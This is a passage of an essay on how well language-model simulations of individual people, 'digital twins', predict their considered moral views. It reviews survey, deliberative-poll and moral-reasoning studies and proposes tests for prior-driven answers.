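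In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats philosophy as a kind of out-of-distribution generalization. We use our intuitions and practices to apply a concept such as honesty or cruelty to familiar cases. He compares these cases to training data. When we do philosophy, we extend the concept to unfamiliar cases and sometimes revise the old practice in the process, as when someone who thought it fine to eat meat decides that it is wrong. On this view, Ruth is extrapolating when she reflects, and the simulator has to extrapolate too in order to predict how she will do it.

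Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept. He suggests that people could refine the same values in different ways and reach different verdicts on, for example, whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We may still care that the refining goes *our* way, even if we could not describe what our way is. He also accepts that people may differ in how they reflect, as well as in where they start. He mostly sets this aside, because his concern is whether AI systems will reason in ways that some human or group of humans would endorse. Someone simulating Ruth cannot set it aside, because a model could be excellent at human-like philosophy in general and still give her the conclusions a thoughtful stranger would reach.

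He distinguishes being good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection (capability) from actually doing it (disposition). He expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability by default, although perhaps not as early as we would like, and considers disposition the harder problem. A simulator can fail in either way. It may be unable to work out how Ruth would weigh an argument, or it may be able to but still give her the balanced, agreeable conclusions that its developers trained it to write.

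A fidelity score does not distinguish between these failures. If the problem is disposition, better instructions or further training might raise the score without any new information about Ruth, so a low score with today's methods does not prove that the model lacks the capability. But however capable the model is, it cannot infer a fact about Ruth that is neither in her interview nor correlated with anything in it. If two people would give the same interview and then reach different conclusions, a simulator that has only the interview must treat them alike.

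### Reflection may make people more predictable

People are hard to predict partly because their answers are noisy. Someone who answers a survey in ten seconds may misread the question or be in a bad mood, and may answer differently two weeks later. Reflection could remove this noise and bring the answer into line with the person's lasting commitments. A simulator that has identified those commitments might then predict the considered view better than the hasty one, in which case fidelity would *rise* between rungs 3 and 4.

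But noise can account for only part of the decline. In the running example, fidelity starts at 0.6. The most generous assumption is that the simulator knows everyone's stable view perfectly and the whole shortfall from 1 comes from noise in the real answers. Even then, removing the noise would multiply fidelity by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, while the formula divides it by 8 over six rungs. With both effects, fidelity at the endpoint would be 0.125 instead of 0.075.

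Reflection also introduces accidents, like the order in which Ruth read her two texts, and ten years of study contain many more of them than a weekend. The net effect on fidelity may differ by topic. A day's thought could raise fidelity a lot on a subject people have never considered, because their first answers may be nearly random, but there is little noise left to remove on one they have argued about all their lives. Researchers can test this by asking the same people the same question before and after a weekend of discussion and comparing the simulator's fidelity each time. If fidelity rises, the first premise is false over that part of the scale, and a steady half-life is the wrong model.

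### Reflective views may converge

According to the convergence defence, the simulated endpoint is mostly prior, but this is not a fault. Suppose people's present answers about chickens have a standard deviation of 20, and ideal reflection would bring everyone close to a common value, with a standard deviation of 2. A simulator that gave that common value for everybody would have no fidelity, since its answers would not differ between people. But it would typically be within about two points of the answer each person would reach on reflection, because those answers would differ so little.

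There are reasons to expect some convergence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could bring them together. Other people make reasoning mistakes that they would recognize as soon as someone pointed them out. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and took this as evidence for objective moral facts on which rational, informed people would converge. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a reply to Smith, offers explanations of past agreement that do not involve moral facts.

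Forethought also questions how far past agreement will extend. People have practical reasons to fit in with those around them, and outward conformity can turn into sincere belief. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 its president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their convergence is little evidence of what solitary or well-protected reflection would have produced. The same doubt would arise if Ruth and her fellow participants agreed more closely after a weekend together.

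Another argument in the essay is that people may agree now because they have reflected so little. Two walkers who set out from the same spot and go ten metres in any direction are still close together. After a hundred miles they may be very far apart, even if their directions differed only slightly. If moral reflection is even partly a random walk like this, longer reflection will increase the differences between people.

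This would be the worst case for a simulator. Suppose each year of reflection adds an independent random shift to a person's view, with a variance one tenth as large as the variance between people at the start. After ten years the total variance has doubled, and the correlation between a person's starting view and their present one is √(1/2), or 0.71. After ninety years the variance is ten times as large as at the start, and the correlation is 0.32. The views have spread out, so the prior is a poor guess for most people, and their starting views have lost most of their predictive value. The correlation also falls more slowly than it would with steady halving, which is another reason not to assume that the formula has the right shape.

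Convergence might still hold for many questions, particularly where disagreement depends on facts that people could learn. But even complete convergence would justify trusting the simulation only if the model's prior were close to the point on which people converged. The defence therefore replaces the need for fidelity with a need for low prior bias, which nobody can check at rung 6 because calibration needs a sample of real answers and there are none. Agreement among living experts would not replace those answers. Carlsmith points out that ethics never gets the empirical feedback that a forecast eventually gets, and that points of consensus feel much less like ground truth.

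Extrapolating the bias from lower rungs is riskier than extrapolating fidelity. A cautious user can assume zero fidelity at the endpoint and plan accordingly, but no assumption about bias is equally cautious, because the bias could go in either direction and be almost as large as the answer scale allows. There is also reason to expect the bias to change near the highest rungs. When asked for a view "after long reflection", a language model may draw on the opinions of people who publish their reflections, and those may differ from the opinions that Ruth and her neighbours would reach with the same amount of time. If a model's simulated people average 70 on the chicken question, the real average after ideal reflection could be 70 or 30, and every answer that researchers could collect up to rung 4 might be the same in both cases.

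## Measuring how fast fidelity falls on questions with known answers

Rungs 0 to 3 of the scale, from a repeated question to a hypothetical situation, concern what Ruth thinks now. Real people can answer these questions in an afternoon, so a researcher can measure fidelity on each rung and fit a half-life to the results.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has interviewed 300 people and wants to know how far to trust simulations of them. She asks everyone roughly twenty questions for each rung, because a simulator can do well on a single question by luck. For rung 0, she repeats questions from the interview. For the other rungs, she hides the answers from the simulator and checks that the interview doesn't contain the same questions in other words.

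She then simulates every answer. For each question, she subtracts the average real answer from each real answer and the average simulated answer from each simulated one. If real people give chickens an average weight of 50 and Ruth says 80, her deviation is +30. If the simulated people average 60 and the simulated Ruth says 65, the simulated deviation is +5. The correlation between the two sets of deviations is the fidelity at that rung. She separately records the prior bias, which in this example is the 10-point difference between the two averages.

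That correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the researcher runs the simulator with no interview, everyone gets the same answer and fidelity is zero, but she learns what the prior is. She can then check whether the simulated Ruth is closer to the prior or to the real Ruth. She should also score each person against a simulation of somebody else. This correlation should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the simulator's score reflects something other than knowledge of individuals.

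A simple statistical model, such as a regression, is a harder baseline for the simulator to beat. The researcher codes the interviews as numbers, trains the regression to predict some participants' answers to the new question from those numbers, and then uses it to predict the other participants' answers. The regression has an advantage because the simulator never sees anyone's answer to that question. But if the regression does much better, the interviews contain information that the simulator failed to use. If both do badly, the interviews may not contain the information needed to predict the answers.

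Finally, she asks the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. If the two sets of deviations correlate at t, and people's underlying views have not changed in between, random fluctuation accounts for a share 1 − t of the variation in their answers. No simulator can predict that part, so fidelity cannot exceed √t. With t at 0.62, the limit is 0.79.

### From correlations to a half-life

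The table shows invented results for the 300 people. Every figure is a correlation with their real answers.

| Rung | Simulation from own interview | Simulation of somebody else | Regression | Same person, weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If fidelity halves every H rungs, its base-2 logarithm falls by 1/H at each rung. The logarithms of the four fidelities are −0.74, −1.40, −1.74 and −2.18. The best-fitting line through them falls by 0.47 per rung, so H is 1/0.47, or about 2.1 rungs. Extending the line gives a fidelity of 0.08 at rung 6.

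If each correlation has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors are independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.4 rungs for H and from 0.04 to 0.15 for fidelity at rung 6. But the errors are not independent, because the same people answer on every rung. A safer method is to draw 300 people from the sample at random, with replacement, redo the whole calculation, and repeat both steps a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results then gives the interval.

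At rung 0, the simulator's transcript includes Ruth's earlier answer, and copying it would score 0.62, so the first figure in the table measures retrieval more than prediction. Without that figure, H rises to 2.5. These invented people also answer hypothetical questions less consistently than ordinary questions, which affects the result. If the researcher divides each fidelity by its limit, √t, and fits all four rungs again, H is 2.4. She should report all three estimates and note that at rung 3 the regression used information from the interviews that the simulator did not.

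### Why average accuracy misleads

Published evaluations often report accuracy, meaning how close the simulated answers are to the real ones on average. If nearly everyone answers a question between 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale, a simulator that predicts 70 for everyone will usually be within 10 points. Its accuracy will be above 90 per cent, even though it cannot distinguish between any two people.

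*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 survey questions and later answered some of them again. A small OpenAI model given each person's survey record predicted their answers with 72.7 per cent accuracy. People repeating their own answers reached 81.6 per cent, so the model was 89 per cent as accurate as they were. Predicting, for every person, the average of what everyone else said did better than the model, reaching 75.6 per cent, or nearly 93 per cent of the human figure.

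Ahn and his co-authors also reviewed 52 empirical papers that used such simulations. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six made the comparison with the average answer. One of the six is a well-known study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents partly from two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's answers to a national survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

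A correlation can mislead in the same way if the researcher computes it across questions for one person. Nearly everyone condemns murder more strongly than queue-jumping, so a simulator whose answers follow that pattern will correlate with Ruth's answers, and with her neighbours' too. Ahn and colleagues computed correlations this way and found an average of 0.35 between a person's answers and the simulated ones. The average of other people's answers had a higher correlation, at 0.42.

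### How little is left after subtracting the averages

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of individual simulations so far, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation and attitudes to hiring algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and predicted the new ones. Most of these questions would be around rung 2.

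For each outcome, they correlated real and simulated answers across people. The average correlation was 0.20 with the full survey record, 0.15 with 14 demographic facts and 0.08 with no personal information. The last figure is above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question. Accuracy hardly changed, at 74.8, 74.6 and 73.4 per cent respectively, while answers picked at random reached 62.9 per cent. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where people might want to look good, so they may also be lower for moral opinions.

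Peng and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with the prior, meaning the answers the model gave with no personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers differed from the prior by 0.175 on average, and from the real people's answers by 0.252. A simulated Ruth's answers would therefore be closer to a simulated stranger's than to Ruth's own. This supports the premise that the model relies on its prior where it lacks evidence about the person, though with such weak evidence, doing so is not necessarily a fault.

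One of their comparisons is more favourable to GPT-4.1. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on some participants' actual answers to each new question and tested it on the others. Without any answers to the new question, GPT-4.1 was as accurate as XGBoost trained on about 75 people's answers, and it matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180. If this performance lasts as far as the reflective endpoint, where nobody can run a survey, GPT-4.1 is a useful substitute for one. But even with 650 people's answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The survey records seem to contain rather little about how these people would answer new questions, whatever method one uses.

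Ahn and colleagues reanalysed 133 of these outcomes for 1,728 people, with GPT-4.1 set to give its most likely answer. The model predicted averages well, with average simulated and real answers correlating at 0.774 across the 133 questions. When they subtracted the real average from both sets of answers, the simulated deviations accounted for 4.4 per cent of the variation in the real ones. The definition of fidelity here requires subtracting the simulated average from the simulated answers instead, which gives 5.7 per cent, corresponding to a fidelity of 0.24. The signal is weak but does come from individuals, because when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the share of variation explained never exceeded 0.04 per cent.

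The simulations explained more of the variation when given richer descriptions, but still little: 0.1 per cent with no personal information, 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full record. A regression trained on other participants' answers explained 9 per cent using the same records. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than GPT-4.1, did slightly worse than it did, though later models may do better.

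Training the model further on human answers increased the spread of its simulated answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the spread in real answers, but the simulated answers matched individuals less well. A user might easily mistake the added variety for better knowledge of each person.

Noise in the real answers cannot explain most of the shortfall. In Twin-2K-500, people answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, and their answers correlated at 0.61 after subtracting the averages. About 61 per cent of the variation between people was therefore stable. Of this, 6 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others, and 55 were specific to the question, as when someone who is lenient about most things is strict about one. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part, and a moral conclusion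 about chickens or assisted dying depends mainly on the question-specific part.

### Posts, messages and other personality data

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reached similar results with several other models. Across 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, accuracy ranged from 68 to 72 per cent, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the correlations were no better than a random baseline. When the models predicted answers to a personality test, survey answers closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the complete record. This fits the idea that fidelity depends on how closely the conditioning data relate to the question, in which case adding a hundred answers about shopping should do little to improve a simulation of Ruth's ethics.

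They also found a large prior bias on a question with moral content. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In a standard vaccination scenario that tests for it, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine. Five of the models, answering as particular people, refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time, so they did not reproduce people's judgments, whether or not those judgments are sound.

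Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, based their simulations on people's own writing instead of surveys. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user would. They compared the results with the answers the models gave without the posts, and with scores drawn at random from a large population sample. The posts helped for some combinations of model and trait, but the models often did as well without them. Longer samples of writing did not reliably reduce the error.

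Their most telling result is on openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. The error was 0.2 for the quarter of users who scored highest, but about 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. Most users in the sample scored high, so a model that assumed everyone was open would look accurate on average while being badly wrong about the exceptions. The models tested are mostly old or small, and these results are about personality rather than moral views. But a simulator that drifted towards the average would likewise be most wrong about people whose moral views are unusual.

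Only one experiment had people judge the simulations, and it was small. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to build several simulations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. Judges ranked the volunteer's real reply to a question alongside simulated replies by how likely each was to be genuine. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years picked the real reply more often than any simulation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the simulated replies to the real one.

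These differences come from one volunteer and twelve judges, so their sizes mean little. Their direction is still a useful warning, because strangers can only judge whether a reply is the sort of thing such a person might say. If the charity's trustees never met the founder, they are in the same position, and their sense that a simulated letter "sounds like him" is poor evidence that he would have agreed with it.

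### An accurate prior on unpublished results

The best counter-evidence comes from an economics discussion paper by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices before the human results were public, so it could not have been repeating published findings.

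Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a random person's at 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned before answering, which means they agreed about two times in three. After allowing for noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that the model picked the life most people preferred in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs, though with wide margins of error.

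When the model answered directly, its valuations were also close to people's. Measured in income, the values it placed on a longer life and on avoiding hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human figures, and the differences were small enough to be chance. When it reasoned before answering, it predicted people's choices better, but its valuations became less accurate and it valued longevity significantly more than people did. If users ask a simulator to think hard on a person's behalf, the extra thinking may therefore reflect the model's priorities rather than the person's.

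These results show an accurate prior. A simulator can predict Ruth's choice better than another person can, even with no information about her, because most people prefer the same life in most pairs and the simulator can predict which one. But such a simulator has no fidelity. On average, about 20 per cent of people truly preferred the less popular life, and predicting who they were would require information about individuals. Abdel Haq and his co-authors supplied first demographics and then answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as money, work and risk. Neither made a meaningful difference, and they write that they cannot establish individual preferences.

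Still, the convergence defence depends on an accurate prior, and this one was accurate on a new question. The vaccination scenario shows that we cannot assume priors will be accurate everywhere. People also agree a good deal, before any reflection, about choosing a pleasant life for themselves, and the experiment provides no evidence about priors for views that people would reach only after years of reflection.

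### Whether anyone has measured the curve

None of these studies measures fidelity over several rungs with the same people, simulator and score, and no published decay curve of that kind has been found. The closest evidence is two figures from Ahn and colleagues for the same 49 questions. People's earlier answers correlate with their later ones at 0.61, so a simulator could score 0.61 at rung 0 by copying the earlier answers. A simulation based on the rest of the person's survey record scores about 0.23. If those questions count as rung 2, fidelity halves roughly every 1.4 rungs and would be about 0.03 at the endpoint. If they count as rung 1, it halves every 0.7 rungs. Both estimates probably overstate how fast fidelity falls at later rungs, because the step from copying an answer to predicting one may cause the largest drop.

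Fidelity can also differ greatly between questions that seem to be on the same rung. Ten of the 49 questions asked whether people supported particular policies. The model recovered 13.4 points of question-specific variation on those, about a quarter of the stable variation, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. The simulator had not seen the answers to either group, and both had ample stable variation to predict. Ahn and his co-authors could not tell whether the survey records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. The policy result is the more encouraging one for moral questions, which resemble policy questions more closely than a test of reasoning does. But because results varied so much between the two groups, a researcher who wants to extrapolate to Ruth's view of chickens should measure the decline on moral questions rather than borrow a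 half-life from consumer research.

The questions must not appear in the model's training data or in the transcript. In another dataset, a model trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.6 per cent of the variation between people in those experiments, but 0.7 per cent in 40 others. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) presents a method for selecting the survey answers that bear on a prediction. The method worked for new people and new products in a pricing task, but the paper does not claim that it carries over to other topics or formats.

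Extending a curve from rungs 0 to 3 up to rung 6 assumes that the rungs are evenly spaced and the rate of halving is steady. It also assumes that ten years of study make a person harder to predict in the same way as a change of topic does. On the first four rungs, the researcher changes the question while Ruth stays the same, but from rung 4 onwards Ruth changes and the question can stay the same. A simulator could predict her present view of chickens exactly but be unable to predict whether the philosopher's essay would persuade her. It could also be wrong about her present view, which she has hardly thought about, and still predict correctly which of the two texts would persuade her.

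## Checking whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

To test whether a simulator can predict changes of mind, a researcher needs people whose opinions were recorded before and after they reflected. The closest testable stand-in for ideal reflection is rung 4, a person's view after days of balanced information and discussion. Political scientists have already recorded such views from hundreds of people.

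### How deliberative polling works

The answers come from deliberative polls, a method that the American political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organizers survey a random sample of the public and bring a group together for a few days. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and hear competing experts in plenary sessions. Then they answer the survey questions again.

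A researcher can test a simulator in a similar way by asking it to answer as each participant, showing it the briefing, asking again, and comparing the simulated changes with the real ones. Two 2026 studies did this, one with an American poll and one with a Korean poll.

### American voters and their opponents

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 poll that brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The models received 13 facts about each voter, such as party, age, income and state. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as each voter, on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of them for every voter, and three other models answered 20 questions for 100 voters. After a briefing, the models answered again without seeing their earlier answers.

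The models differed most from people on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "they just don't know enough". A negative figure on these questions is meant to show that hostility fell.

| Who answered | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

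Real people became slightly less hostile, while the people GPT-5.1 simulated became more hostile. Those simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama also became less hostile, but their shift was 5 to 7 times as large as the human one, according to Wali and Tayyab's figures. Those simulated by DeepSeek barely changed.

The directions of these shifts are more reliable than the multiples. One of the five statements is that the other side "have good reasons", so a higher score on it means less hostility, but the averages were calculated without reversing it. Real participants rose by a full point on that statement, which cancels about half of their combined fall on the other four. With that score reversed, the human shift is about −0.62, Gemini's is −1.31 and GPT-5.1's is +0.53. Gemini's shift is then about twice the human one, and GPT-5.1's is still in the wrong direction.

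Average shifts are also a poor measure of fidelity, which depends on whether a simulated person's answer moves when the real person's does. On these five questions, real participants' answers changed by about two points on average, whether up or down. Wali and Tayyab found that GPT-5.1 moved a person's answer in the opposite direction from that person's own change in an average of 52.6 per cent of cases, excluding those where either answer stayed the same. Choosing directions at random would give a rate of about 50 per cent, though they take their result as evidence that the reversal is widespread.

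GPT-5.1 did better on policy. It shifted in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five about opponents, and its average shift was within 0.04 points of people's. However, 59 per cent of its policy answers changed by less than a point, compared with 33 per cent of people's.

The comparison is also least fair to the models on questions about opponents, where they did worst. The models only read, whereas the voters had spent a weekend in the same rooms as their opponents, which may have softened their views more than any briefing could. When Wali and Tayyab added simulated comments from other participants, GPT-5.1 reversed on one question about opponents instead of four, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled.

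### A briefing about pasta and chess

To find out what caused the reversal, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics like the history of pasta, gardening and chess, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both moved by −0.75 on the questions about opponents.

Wali and Tayyab infer that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal by making the model fall back on a stereotype of how partisans behave. They call this self-sycophancy, and support it with a version of the questions that named the parties. After the same briefing, GPT-5.1's simulated people became more critical of the opposing party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09). Gemini's changes went the opposite way (−0.34 and +0.42). Wali and Tayyab describe Gemini's result as in-group favouritism, although at face value +0.42 means that its simulated people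 became more critical of their own party. They acknowledge that behaviour alone can't establish what happens inside a model.

The −0.75 shift after the chess article matters more for anyone using a simulator. An article about chess gives nobody a reason to think better of their political opponents, yet it moved the simulated answers more than three times as far as the published human figure. A user who had tested only the political briefing would have attributed the change to its arguments, even though irrelevant text can also produce such a change. If the two effects add, the political content contributed −0.61 to Gemini's shift and +1.25 to GPT-5.1's.

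### Korean groups that end in the same place

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated the discussion as well as the reading. They gave six models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and put these agents in groups of six to discuss policy questions, such as whether to protect the environment mainly through penalties or voluntary effort. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and privately chose between two positions before the discussion and after every round.

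With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, the agents' starting views had little effect on their group's final views. On six of seven questions, groups ended with similar views whether all six agents had started for a position, all six against it, or three on each side. In some groups, most agents ended up holding a view that none of the six had held at the start.

Other models were less uniform. On childcare and education policy, every GPT-6-luna group finished unanimously on the same side, regardless of where it started. On climate technology, its groups that started in favor of a position ended with all six agents in favor, while those that started against it ended with only about two in favor. A result for one model and one question may therefore not hold for another.

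Jang and colleagues then reran the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements. Depending on the model, 39 to 44 per cent of these isolated agents changed sides, compared with 41 to 50 per cent of those in live discussions. In five of the six models, the groups also ended with nearly the same split, differing by an average of less than half an agent out of six. Other agents' arguments had some effect, mostly on the question about penalties, where GPT-6-sol's agents had been most divided at the start.

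It would be surprising if two in five people switched sides after stating their own opinion three times, although people can change their minds by thinking alone and the study has no human comparison for this condition. Some of the agents' changes reflected instability, since asking them the same question again without any discussion changed 5 to 30 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

Agents changed sides much less often when Jang and colleagues added one line to the first round reminding each agent which side it supported. The share of agents who changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero with GPT-6-sol, and to between 1 and 15 per cent with the other models. If one sentence can have this much effect on whether a simulated person changes sides, the simulation is not good evidence of how open-minded the real person is, with or without that sentence.

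### The nuclear reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' first survey records, which gave age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of the arguments for and against resuming construction, then held three rounds of discussion. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side. For the last column, the prompt also included what each agent's real counterpart had answered in the first survey.

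| Who answered | At the start | After information | After discussion | After discussion, with the real first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
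| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |

The real panel ended with 59.2 per cent for resuming, while all six models ended with a majority for halting, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was tiny. Yet all six correctly named the panel's decision when asked about it directly.

The percentages in the real panel's row leave out undecided members, so they understate how much the panel changed. The undecided fell from 35.8 per cent of the panel to 3.3 per cent. When they are included, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent.

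When the agents were reminded of the real people's first answers, five of the six models produced a majority for resuming. This apparently large improvement came mostly from copying. After reading the summaries, 30 to 49 per cent of the reminded agents disagreed with the answer in the reminder, yet nearly all of these ended on the side given in the reminder. Some of the real people will have changed their minds during the three days, and a simulator that copies their first answers can't reproduce those changes.

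### Five tests for an answer driven by the prior

Anyone with access to a simulator can adapt these experiments to a single person. The table uses Ruth, her interview and the two texts about chickens.

| Test | What to do | Result that counts against the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the starting view | Tell the simulator that Ruth begins at 20, at 50 or at 80 | She ends at about the same number each time |
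| Swap the person | Replace her interview with other people's | They all end where she does |
| Remove the arguments | Ask for her view after reflection, but leave out both texts | Her view changes as much as it did with them |
| Use irrelevant text | Replace the two texts with articles of the same length about chess | Her view still changes |
| Restate the starting view | Add one line saying what she thinks now | The change disappears |

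These tests don't require a real answer from Ruth, so they work even at rung 6, where nobody can measure fidelity or prior bias. If the simulated Ruth ends her ideal reflection at 60, and a simulated farmer and monk do too, we learn very little about Ruth from that number.

The first test can also measure how much of an initial difference remains. Suppose the three simulated Ruths start at 20, 50 and 80 and end at 58, 60 and 62. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 60 points to 4, so about 7 per cent of it remains. If real people who start 60 points apart still differ by 40 points after a weekend on the same texts, about 67 per cent remains, and the simulator is erasing differences that real people keep. This test works best on a subject the interview doesn't cover, because otherwise the simulator would have to reconcile an invented starting view with what Ruth said.

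The three Ruths could converge because of the model's prior or because the texts contain a decisive argument. Removing the texts helps to separate these explanations. If the Ruths still converge, the endpoint was already in the model, but if they converge only when they have the texts, the texts may have persuaded them.

The model's prior may differ from its answer to a blank prompt. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol about climate technology without describing anyone, it chose renewable energy over recycling every time. Only 12 per cent of its simulated Koreans did, and groups that began evenly split ended with about a quarter of their members in favour of renewable energy. The groups had moved towards the simulated population's usual answer, but a user who checked only the blank prompt would have wrongly concluded that the prior played no part. Averaging the model's answers based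 on a few dozen other people's interviews gives a better estimate of the prior for someone like Ruth.

Each version needs many runs, since identical prompts can produce different answers. With 50 runs of a yes-or-no question, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a 5-point difference between two versions could easily be due to chance.

Failing a test is more informative than passing all five. A caricature of Ruth would pass most of them, because it depends on her interview and responds to the texts, though it exaggerates. The restatement test is the hardest to interpret, because a sensible simulator should use Ruth's present view. The effect of a reminder counts against the simulation when the interview had already made that view plain, because the reminder then adds no information.

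### Why thoughtful-sounding reasons are weak evidence

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on whether the simulated Ruth's explanation sounds like the product of long reflection. Kasat and colleagues put six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including the trolley problem and the case of a man who steals a drug to save his wife. They classified more than 600 answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract ethical principles. About 86 per cent of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people.

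The stage hardly varied with the dilemma. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Some models produced reasoning from the top of the scale but then selected an action that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism", by which they mean that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that usually underlies it in people.

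The data don't fully support that interpretation. Other language models graded the answers, with no human coders to check the grades, and they may share the graded models' bias toward lofty language. Psychologists also dispute Kohlberg's scale. Most importantly, the models weren't simulating particular people, and giving them a detailed interview with a person might change how they write.

The narrower finding is enough to make polished reasons poor evidence that a simulation is faithful. If a model writes about dignity and universal principles in response to almost any dilemma, such language is nearly as likely in an unfaithful simulation of Ruth as in a faithful one. Even after ten years of study, a faithfully simulated Ruth might still talk about pain relief and relatives in a hurry.

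Jang and colleagues found something similar when two AI judges rated their transcripts. Isolated agents' statements scored at least as high for justification and respect as statements from live discussions. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored about as well as, or better than, groups in which nearly half did. A user reading only the transcripts could not have told which agents had responded to an argument.

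### What thin profiles and short discussions leave open

Both deliberation studies gave the simulator very little information about each person. Nobody could predict from Ruth's age, province and party how she would respond to a philosophical argument, so the failures may be partly due to missing information.

The most useful thing to add to a simulation of a person may be her present view. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain read three Reddit comments on each of three topics, and six models each simulated every participant. When the models were given people's real starting views, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction. When they had to generate the starting views themselves, all six went wrong. In a further test of three of the models, leaving out demographic and personality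 data made no consistent difference.

Even when the models started from the right views, they changed people's simulated answers too often and by too little. Their rankings of which comments a person would find convincing also had almost no correlation with that person's own rankings. This is discouraging for the question about chickens, where Ruth's conclusion depends on which of two texts she finds more persuasive.

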